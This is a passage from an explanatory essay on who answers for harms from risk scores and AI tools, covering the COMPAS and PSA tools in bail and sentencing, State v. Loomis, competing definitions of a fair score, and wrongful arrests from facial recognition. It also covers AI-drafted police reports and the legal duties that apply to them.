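Liability can also slow the adoption of useful systems. An alarm might save ten patients and, by making nurses less watchful, cause the death of one. Its developer would be liable for the death but earn only a licence fee for the lives saved, and might reasonably stop selling it. Something similar happened in the United States, where lawsuits drove several manufacturers of childhood vaccines out of the market. Under a 1986 law, a public fund compensates families for certain vaccine injuries regardless of fault.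 A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents finances the fund. Such a fund for medical AI would keep useful products on sale and still compensate victims. It would also give developers less reason to be careful, so it makes sense only if a regulator can withdraw the product.

Making accountability explicit also helps victims know where to bring a claim. A patient's family cannot be expected to find out which company ran the data connection, let alone prove that it was at fault. European data protection law already has a suitable rule. If several organisations are responsible for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can recover shares from the others. This is hard on a hospital whose supplier goes bankrupt, but the hospital, unlike the patient, chose the supplier and can insure against its failure.

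The remaining argument for accountability is that it helps people find and correct errors. Bovens counted learning among its purposes, since other organisations can also learn from a public inquiry what to avoid. But people hide errors when they expect punishment. Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) and expected the best-led units to have the fewest. They had the most on record, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. The sample was small, but the result is a reason not to judge a hospital by how many errors it reports.

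American aviation deals with this by usually sparing pilots a penalty if they break a rule unintentionally and report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A hospital could make a similar promise to a nurse who reports a silent alarm, and still compensate the patient.

Organisations need different treatment because they can avoid learning about errors. Reed and colleagues observe that a company that monitors its AI closely collects evidence against itself, while one that barely looks can plead ignorance. A regulator can remove that advantage by requiring monitoring and punishing a failure to monitor more heavily than the faults monitoring finds. Under the hospital clause, a medical director who never counts the missed patients breaks the rule, while one who counts them and finds too many has a week to repair the alarm.

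## Who answers when a risk score informs bail or sentencing?

American courts adopted risk scores, which judges see when setting bail or passing sentence, partly in the hope of releasing fewer people who would reoffend and jailing fewer who would not. A court can count the people it released who reoffended, but not the people it jailed who would not have. A hospital, by contrast, can count from its own records how many deteriorating patients its alarm missed.

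### From a criminal record to a number

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), funded by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, has a public formula. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge and past record, and leaves out race and gender. To estimate the risk of missing a court date, it gives 1 point for a pending charge, 1 for any earlier conviction, 2 for one missed hearing in the past two years (4 for two or more), and 1 for an older missed hearing. A defendant with a pending charge, a conviction and one recent missed hearing gets 4 of 7 points, which converts to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. The PSA also rates the risk of a new crime on a separate six-point scale and uses a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime.

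Each county adds a Decision Making Framework to recommend a form of release, because a score such as 4 does not specify one. The framework combines the scores with local law, resources and tolerance for risk. The weights behind the scores come from data on past defendants, but local officials chose the policy that links a score to "cash bail".

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, used risk scores. Court staff looked up each defendant's record, calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores and printed them with the recommendation and the facts behind them. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and heard from both lawyers. At one hearing, reported by PBS Wisconsin, the prosecution wanted $300 in cash from a man with three pending cases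 and a missed court date. The defence wanted a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no deposit. The court official called it "a close call" and followed the PSA recommendation of a signature bond.

COMPAS, the best-known score used in sentencing, is much less open because its developer, Northpointe (now called equivant), keeps the weights secret. The company built it to help prison and probation staff plan supervision and treatment. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the core scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The judge receives a report with three bars, each from 1 to 10, showing the risks of misconduct before trial, reoffending and violent reoffending.

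### State v. Loomis

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in La Crosse, Wisconsin, to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. They dropped the charges related to the shooting on terms that let the judge consider them in sentencing.

Loomis scored high on all three COMPAS risk measures. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not intended to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

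Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of the score violated his right to due process in three ways: he could not check the accuracy of a secret method, the score was based on the behaviour of a group, and it took his gender into account. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

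In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis. In response to his complaint about secrecy, the majority noted that he had seen the same scores as the judge, along with a list of 21 questions and answers about his record. He could correct a wrong answer, such as the number of his arrests, and argue that other facts made the score misleading. The two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used gender, because its method was secret. The court still held that using gender promoted accuracy, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it.

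The court did restrict the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the developer has used trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
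- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the comparison is with a national sample, nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment;
- COMPAS was designed for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

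These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the score but no way to know the size or direction of its error. They help the defendant even less. Loomis could dispute his twelve arrests, but not how much they should count, whom COMPAS had compared him with, or how his gender had affected his score.

The restrictions are also hard to apply. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison but may use it, with other evidence, to decide whether that person would be safe on probation. When a defendant faces either prison or probation, those are nearly the same question. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. It is not obvious how a higher court would determine which a judge had done.

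Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. She wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get," but it had refused, without giving a reason, Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy.

Loomis ultimately lost because the trial judge, when refusing him a new sentencing hearing, said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score. His own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. The ruling rewards the wrong behaviour, because a judge who admits that the score decided a close case risks reversal, while one who says it merely confirmed the decision is safe. The Dane County official who said openly that the PSA had settled a close call was more transparent than *Loomis*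 encourages judges to be. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Two definitions of a fair score

Two months before the Wisconsin decision, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis that made COMPAS notorious. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) followed more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years after they were scored. The tool's mistakes tended to hurt black defendants and help white ones. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of black defendants as low risk, compared with 48 per cent of white defendants.

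Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objected that these statistics ignored the different rates at which the two groups reoffended. The company preferred to ask whether a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. In ProPublica's data the likelihoods were roughly the same, with 63 per cent of black defendants rated medium or high risk reoffending, compared with 59 per cent of white defendants.

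Both sides were right about the numbers. Suppose a score sorts two groups of 100 people, and one group reoffends more often than the other:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Rated high-risk | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 50, of whom 30 reoffend |
| Rated low-risk | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 50, of whom 10 reoffend |
| Chance that a high-risk person reoffends | 60% | 60% |
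| Non-reoffenders wrongly rated high-risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly rated low-risk | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The score is equally calibrated: in both groups, people rated "high-risk" have a 60 per cent chance of reoffending and people rated "low-risk" have a 20 per cent chance. Yet among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are almost twice as likely as those in group B to be rated high-risk.

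No cleverer score can escape this. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of high-risk people who reoffend, FPR the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high-risk, and FNR the share of reoffenders wrongly rated low-risk. Out of every person in the group, p × (1 − FNR) are correctly rated high-risk and (1 − p) × FPR are wrongly rated high-risk. The ratio of wrong to right must equal (1 − PPV) / PPV, so

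FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR, unless the score never wrongly rates anyone high-risk or never rates a reoffender high-risk. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels.

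A court could equalise the error rates by setting a different cut-off for each race, but that would probably be unconstitutional in the United States, and a "high-risk" label would then mean different things depending on the defendant's race. Calibration seems more useful than equal error rates to a judge who has to interpret a score. ProPublica's finding still matters, because mistaken high scores that fall mainly on one group are a reason to attach milder consequences to a high score. Calibration also does not correct for biased data. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate how often black defendants commit crimes.

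ProPublica's data also contained a processing error. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), it raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it lowers the share of high-risk defendants who reoffended but barely changes the error rates that caused the dispute.

COMPAS's secret method added little accuracy over simpler ones. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted about 67 per cent of the Broward outcomes correctly, compared with about 65 per cent for COMPAS. Abrahamson's opinion had already cited a study in which gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests predicted as well as COMPAS.

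### What judges do with the scores

The arguments over COMPAS are now a decade old, and many courts use simpler tools for bail. The PSA has reached more than 40 jurisdictions, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tested it on local cases in South Dakota. Because its formula is public, the PSA avoids Loomis's main complaint. Dane County ran the first randomised trial to test whether it improves decisions.

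From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judge the PSA if the last digit of the case number was even and withheld it if the digit was odd. The clerk assigned the numbers in order, so prosecutors could not steer cases into one group. In the early data of Imai and colleagues, covering 1,891 people, the PSA hardly changed bail decisions overall. In each group, 705 people got a signature bond, out of 943 without the PSA and 948 with it.

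Similar totals can hide changes in individual cases, so *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation. The judge departed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases without seeing it and 25 per cent after seeing it. The PSA was usually harsher than the judge. Among cases where it recommended cash bail, the judge gave a signature bond instead in 57 per cent when the PSA was hidden and 48 per cent when it was available.

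Nobody can observe what a person held on cash bail would have done on a signature bond. The random split gets around part of this problem. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, so if more of them get a signature bond in one group, fewer of them faced unnecessary cash bail there. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and that following its recommendations automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. The data are incomplete and cover only one judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes of the first analysis.

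*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58 per cent when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28 per cent of people committed new crimes with the PSA and 27 per cent without it, a gap that chance could easily explain. The PSA also made no significant difference to violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

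Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the scores did not separate people well, since those with high and low scores for missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. Second, bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants. If that estimate is right, even a perfect score could not have done much, because the bail decision had little effect on crime.

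MDRC found that Mecklenburg County in North Carolina released more people after adopting the PSA in 2014, without an increase in missed hearings or new charges. The county changed other policies at the same time and had already used another risk tool, so the PSA may not have caused these results. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia and found that risk scores lengthened sentences for high-risk offenders and shortened them for low-risk ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges often made exceptions for young offenders, treating youth as a reason for leniency even though it raised their risk scores.

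That kind of override is a legitimate disagreement about what a sentence is for, but others look more like mistakes. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky overrode a recommendation of leniency more often for black defendants than for white ones at the same moderate risk. Judges therefore need the power to override, but someone should check how they use it.

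### Who answers for what

A defendant with a misleading score faces three possible culprits, and the American system questions only one of them closely.

| | Judge | Developer | Agency or county that chose the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for | The decision and the reasons | Supplying the tool as agreed | Choosing and maintaining the tool |
| To whom | A higher court | The agency that buys or adopts it | Elected officials and voters, mostly in theory |
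| By what standard | Proper reasons, supported by facts and law | The contract, if there is one | Often none fixed in advance |
| With what consequence | Reversal, but almost never damages | Possible loss of the customer | Criticism |
| Information and authority | Sees the score, perhaps not the method; can ignore it | Knows the method and can change it | Can demand a local test or stop using the tool |

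Judges in the United States are generally immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. The Supreme Court applied this immunity broadly in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978). An Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without a hearing or a lawyer for the girl, who was told that she was having her appendix out. She sued when she learned the truth, but the Court held that the judge was immune, reasoning that judges who feared lawsuits would decide cases to protect themselves. That argument is sound in general, and it applies to bail, where fear of blame already pushes judges towards detention. But immunity also means that a person jailed because of a wrong score has no claim against the judge.

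Suing the developer is not much easier. In 2017 a New Jersey court released a man after a PSA, and prosecutors accused him of killing someone a few days later. The victim's mother sued the foundation behind the PSA under the state's product liability law. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) because the PSA was not a "product" under that law. A different claim might succeed elsewhere, particularly against a company that sells its score. In *Loomis*, the developer did not have to explain anything and was not allowed to when it asked.

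The agency was not held accountable either. Wisconsin's corrections department had chosen COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, and four years later nobody had completed a study of whether it worked on Wisconsin's population. That study was surely the department's job, but the department was not on trial. The court responded by warning judges that the study was missing, though they had no means of conducting it themselves.

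Dane County did better than most by testing its tool in a randomized trial. Even so, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), the county decided to provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The trial's final results arrived four years later. A county that waits for proof before adopting a tool should also have to say what result would make it stop using the tool.

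California comes closer to this by requiring audits of pretrial tools every three years. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, recommends that other states do the same and that agencies refuse to buy secret tools. It also recommends showing judges a probability instead of a label, because mock jurors told that someone is "high risk" greatly overestimate the danger. In the toy table, a judge who reads "60 per cent" at least knows that four in ten such people would not reoffend.

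### Is an appeal enough?

Appeals are useful because they force judges to give reasons, can free defendants, and can produce published rulings that bind other courts. They also hold judges to account without making them personally afraid of the defendants before them.

Appeal works badly when time is short. A person jailed because they cannot pay $500 bail may lose their job within a week, and may plead guilty to get out before a higher court reviews the bail decision. Loomis waited about three years after his sentencing for the ruling, which was half of his prison term.

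Appeals are also poorly suited to catching a faulty risk score. In Wisconsin, the higher court reviews whether the judge reasoned properly, and the defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that an improper factor influenced the sentence. A judge can reason properly from a wrong score, and one defendant's case reveals little about calibration, which can be assessed only across hundreds of cases. A reversal corrects one sentence but leaves the scoring tool in use for other defendants.

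A fast appeal is therefore an adequate consequence when a judge reasons poorly, but not when the tool is faulty. A faulty tool calls for the remedies in the court clause, which are yearly public tests, withdrawal of the score if it fails them, and a fixed payment for each day in jail that a mistake caused. People can be paid without suing judges. Germany, for example, pays a fixed daily sum to many people held before trial whose cases end without a conviction, even when the detaining judge did nothing wrong.

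### Principles, and a rule that would not apply

A task force set up by the Council on Criminal Justice, a non-partisan American policy organisation, produced *Principles for the Use of AI in Criminal Justice* (2025). The *Principles* call for "clear chains of responsibility for AI decisions", access to validation data, and procedures for redressing harm. They do not specify who is ultimately responsible or what consequences they would face. More usefully, the *Principles* call for systems to outperform the alternatives or match them at lower cost. In Dane County, decisions were as good without the PSA as with it, and the tool required extra work from court staff, so by that standard the county would need a good reason to keep it. The Council asks for less oversight of simple checklists than of complex AI because people can audit checklists easily. That is reasonable if the concern is secrecy,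 but the Dane County trial suggests that an easily audited tool can still fail to help.

European law is firmer. The AI Act classes as high-risk both systems that help judges apply the law to the facts of a case and many that law enforcement bodies use to assess the risk of reoffending. From December 2027, their developers will have to meet requirements on documentation, logging and accuracy. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. It is less clear whether the Act covers a tool like the PSA, since a points card that a clerk can add up by hand may not count as AI.

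In the United States, the most prominent proposal is Federal Rule of Evidence 707. Federal courts already test an expert's methods for reliability before a jury hears the expert, but a party might avoid that test by presenting a machine's output through a technician who only ran the machine. Rule 707 would apply the same test to the output. After public comments, an advisory committee of judges and lawyers redrafted the rule. Under the new draft, the party offering AI evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to notify the other side in advance. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the new text but recommends no action on it yet.

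The committee that oversees the federal rules agreed in June to send proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A symposium in October was to consider whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project. Even if they revive the rule, it is unlikely to take effect soon, since Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it was more than three years away.

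Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis, because it would bind only federal courts and most of the federal rules of evidence do not apply to bail hearings or sentencing. Wisconsin has a similar exception, so its Supreme Court did not consider whether COMPAS would pass the reliability test for experts. A prosecutor who wanted to show a jury the output of an AI system might one day have to bring someone who can explain it, but would not have to do so to show a judge a risk score before the judge chooses between probation and prison.

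## Who answers when police rely on AI?

Police can jail someone because of an AI system's output well before that person has a lawyer to question it. In the United States, a detective who wants to arrest a suspect often asks a judge for a warrant, and the judge hears only from the police. The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the suspect committed the crime. Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues in *Plausible Cause* (2017) that this requirement is less about numbers than about making the police explain their inference to a judge who can examine it. The judge is therefore a forum in Bovens's sense, but knows little beyond what the detective chooses to disclose.

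### What a match is worth

Face search software turns the face in a photograph into a list of numbers and compares it with the numbers for every photograph in a database, such as mugshots, driving licences or pictures copied from social media. It gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the highest-scoring photographs in order. Some systems return only photographs that score above a threshold. Others always return the same number of photographs, so police get a list of names even if the culprit's photograph is not in the database.

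Suppose a database holds 10 million photographs of different people, and the software wrongly matches a stranger's photograph one time in a million. A search will produce about ten matches to innocent people. If the software also finds the culprit, there are eleven candidates, and each has roughly a one in eleven chance of being the culprit before police consider other evidence. The top candidate probably has a better chance than the bottom one. But if the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent, and the list may look much the same.

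Independent evidence can change these odds quickly. Suppose the culprit owns a model of car that one person in a hundred owns, and police find that a candidate owns the same model. On average, 0.1 of the ten innocent candidates would own it, so the chance that this candidate is the culprit rises to 1 in 1.1, or about 91 per cent.

A detective who sees a resemblance in a candidate's photograph adds very little evidence, because the software picked all eleven people for their resemblance. If the detective would also see a resemblance in nine of the ten innocent candidates, the chance that this candidate is the culprit rises only from one in eleven to one in ten. A witness who picks the candidate from a photo line-up may be making the same mistake as the software.

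Similarity scores make a match look stronger than it is. *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) reports that a 93 per cent match helped Florida police to arrest Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child. The score measures how alike two images are on a scale the supplier chose, not how likely the suspect is to be guilty. In the example above, all eleven candidates might score 93.

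Raising the threshold would exclude some innocent candidates but also some culprits. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) points out that medicine makes such trade-offs explicitly, weighing the harm of each kind of error. Police could do the same, and a lower threshold would be reasonable if officers actually treated each result as a lead to investigate. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. This small number includes only the cases that became public, and nobody knows how many innocent people pleaded guilty.

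### The officer

Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in Kentucky after a face search matched him to a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent check. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued Ryan Kilmer, the Florence police detective on the case, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Osorio says in his complaint that under the department's own policy, officers may use a match only as a lead, not to establish identity.

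In November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. Meredith also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

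Meredith's second point matters because courts seldom blame a detective for relying on an arrest warrant that a neutral judge approved. The detective loses that protection if they misled the judge, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, and a full account would not have shown probable cause. A detective can mislead a judge by omission, for example by not saying that the identification came from software.

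Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" when they acted. He argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation. Meredith rejected the defence for now, but at this stage a court assumes the complaint's factual claims are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, no court has found that he did what Osorio alleges, and he can raise immunity again once there is evidence.

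The ruling should help other people in Osorio's position, though it does not bind other courts. If judges required an earlier case about face recognition before calling the right clearly established, the first victims of every new police technology would lose. It seems fairer to ask whether any competent detective would have known that an unverified tip, from software or from a stranger on the phone, is not enough.

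### The city

A detective may be personally liable but is unlikely to pay. Joanna Schwartz found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that officers had contributed 0.02 per cent of the money that plaintiffs recovered in the civil rights cases she studied. Their employers paid almost all the rest. A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but it is not automatically liable for its officers' constitutional violations. The person suing must show that a city policy or custom caused the violation, or that the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious need for training. Courts usually require a pattern of similar violations, which is hardest for the first victims of a new technology to show.

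Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives, Lucas Heck. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) sets out her allegations. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a facial recognition search on the photo from a fake ID that a bank thief had used, and the software returned a photo of Lipps from social media as a possible lead. Heck then requested a warrant without investigating properly, although Lipps differed from the woman in the security footage in build, facial features and tattoos. Police arrested her in July 2025. She spent about six months in jail and was released on Christmas Eve, after bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home and her car.

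Lipps also alleges that the Fargo police knew the risks of face recognition but did not train or supervise their officers. Dave Zibolski, then the police chief, admitted in March 2026 that the investigation had contained errors. He apologised to the community but not to Lipps (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). But in court, the city denies all her allegations and wants the judge to dismiss the case permanently (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*). The chief's admission is good evidence that somebody made a mistake, but it does not prove that the city was deliberately indifferent beforehand.

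Even if Lipps wins, the court will have to decide how much of the six months Fargo caused. She spent part of the time in a Tennessee jail while officials there dealt with alleged probation violations in an unrelated case. A North Dakota court set bail at $100,000, which she could not pay. The West Fargo police, who ran the search, are not defendants.

Training is also central to a case in Reno, Nevada. Jason Killinger says that a casino's face recognition system mistook him for a man it had banned, and that a police officer jailed him in 2023 even though he had shown identification. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) raises the further problem that the police were relying on a private security system. A police department has little control over the accuracy of casinos' systems, but it can teach officers what to do when a face recognition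 match conflicts with a driving licence.

Detroit went furthest in changing its rules, and did so under a settlement. In January 2020 its police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches. His old licence photograph had ranked only ninth on the list of candidates. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video had then picked him out of a photo line-up. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

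In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to stop arresting people solely because of a face search, or because of a line-up that follows directly from one. It also promised training and an audit of past cases in which police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, though the settlement is not a finding that the city broke the law. The line-up rule matters because a witness may pick the suspect only for his resemblance to the culprit, which is also why the software selected him, so the identification can wrongly seem to confirm the match.

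### The supplier

The companies that made the software are not defendants in the lawsuits by Osorio, Lipps or Dillon, and Williams did not sue one either. Federal civil rights law mainly covers people who exercise state power, which a software company usually does not. Suppliers also tell police not to treat a match as an identification. In Ohio, a trial judge excluded evidence from a murder case in which detectives had relied on Clearview AI, a company that searches billions of photographs from the internet. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* notes that Clearview agrees its results are not probable cause. The two Cleveland police employees involved in the search testified that they had never received face recognition training. Prosecutors appealed, and criminal defence lawyers supported the judge in a NACDL brief, arguing that the detective had misled the court that issued the search warrant.

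A warning in the terms of use is a fair excuse if the supplier's only fault is that its system sometimes returns a wrong candidate, since every face search system does. It is a much weaker excuse if the supplier knows that customers ignore the warning or if it exaggerates the system's accuracy. In 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a maker of face recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product was free of racial and gender bias. The company accepted an order not to make such claims unless it could support them. The order protects police buyers from false advertising but does not compensate people they wrongly arrest.

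Sometimes the supplier is another public body. The sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, runs a face search system that other police forces use. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, along with the city, two officers and the sheriff of Jacksonville. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) no longer names the Pinellas sheriff. As in Fargo, the people who ran the search and the people who made the arrest worked for different bodies.

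### What the defence may see

Dillon's lawyers have since proposed another version of the complaint. It alleges that police had contradictory results from other face searches, and that licence plate readers had found no trace of Dillon's vehicles, but that the judge who signed the warrant saw none of this. If that is true, disclosing the match would not have been enough, because one search that points to Dillon means much less if other searches point elsewhere.

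In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court decided what a defendant may learn about a facial recognition search. Police investigating a robbery had sent video to New York, where a detective ran the search and reported Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Witnesses then chose him from a set of photographs. The court ordered prosecutors to disclose details of the software and its error rates, any changes the analyst had made to the picture, the analyst's qualifications, and the other candidates the search returned.

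The list of candidates may be the most useful item. It could show that Arteaga ranked ninth, as Williams did, or that another candidate lived near the shop. With the error rates, an expert could redo the arithmetic for the actual database. Jurors would not need to understand how the software measures a face to use any of this.

But the ruling binds only courts in New Jersey, and it helps only people who know that a search took place. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how police can build a case around evidence they found afterwards, such as a car or a confession, without mentioning the software that first led them to the suspect. A defendant who pleads guilty early may never learn that police used it. The duty to disclose should therefore apply when police ask for the warrant and again when prosecutors bring charges, even if no defence lawyer has asked.

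### Reports that software drafts

AI can also affect the account that the judge reads. Axon, the main American supplier of police body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that turns a camera's audio into a draft report for the officer to edit. Police reports are often the only official record of an incident. Ferguson's *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) points out that they influence decisions about probable cause, detention and plea bargains.

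Software that drafts police reports from audio can leave out anything that nobody said aloud and include things that someone else said. In Heber City, Utah, it drafted a report saying that an officer had turned into a frog, because a film was playing in the background. Techdirt still cites the incident in criticizing such tools. Any officer would notice that error, but might well miss one that attributes a passenger's words to the driver.

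California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police departments to have a policy on reports written with the help of AI. Each report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed it and the facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the tool and which recordings it used. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Axon had designed Draft One, its AI report-writing tool, not to keep drafts.

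Keeping the draft is the most valuable of these requirements. If an officer testifies that a suspect threatened them, a defence lawyer can check whether the threat was in the draft or the officer added it, and whether anyone says it on the recording. Without the draft, an officer could blame a mistake on the software and nobody could tell whether that was true. The signature makes clear who answers for the report, but whether signing makes officers read it more carefully is a general question about human oversight.

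*Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes how an Arizona judge released a man suspected of drunk driving after learning that the officer had used AI to write the arrest report. The judge did not find probable cause. Caution is reasonable when a judge cannot tell which statements come from the officer. But the use of AI does not show that a report is false, and a judge who could compare the report with the draft and the video could better decide whether there was probable cause.

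### Britain's equality duty

South Wales Police used live face recognition to scan crowds in Cardiff, comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had probably been scanned twice, was able to sue the force without having been arrested. In *Bridges* (2020) the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and its assessment of the risks to privacy was inadequate.

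The force had also breached the public sector equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found that understandable but said it did not excuse the police, because a public authority cannot delegate this duty. Bridges had to prove only that the police had not properly checked for bias, not that the software was biased. American plaintiffs have no closely equivalent duty to rely on.

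He won a declaration that the force had broken the law, but no damages. In 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, issued national guidance on watchlists and on where forces may use live face recognition. The Home Office began consulting on a dedicated law in December 2025.

That same month, The Guardian reported on tests of the software that British police used to search stored photographs. At one setting, searches for someone absent from the database returned a false match 0.04 per cent of the time for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people. Police leaders had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, but reversed the change after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. The legal duty to check for bias, set out in *Bridges*, applied throughout,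 so it evidently does not ensure that police act on what they find.

### When a policy becomes a duty

According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's policy treats a match as only a lead. That rule supplies a standard, one of the six things that explicit accountability needs, but it does not specify who answers to Osorio or what he gets if a detective ignores it. Breaking a department's policy does not in itself violate the Constitution, so he had to rely on the Fourth Amendment. The policy could still help him show that Kilmer knew a match was only a lead.

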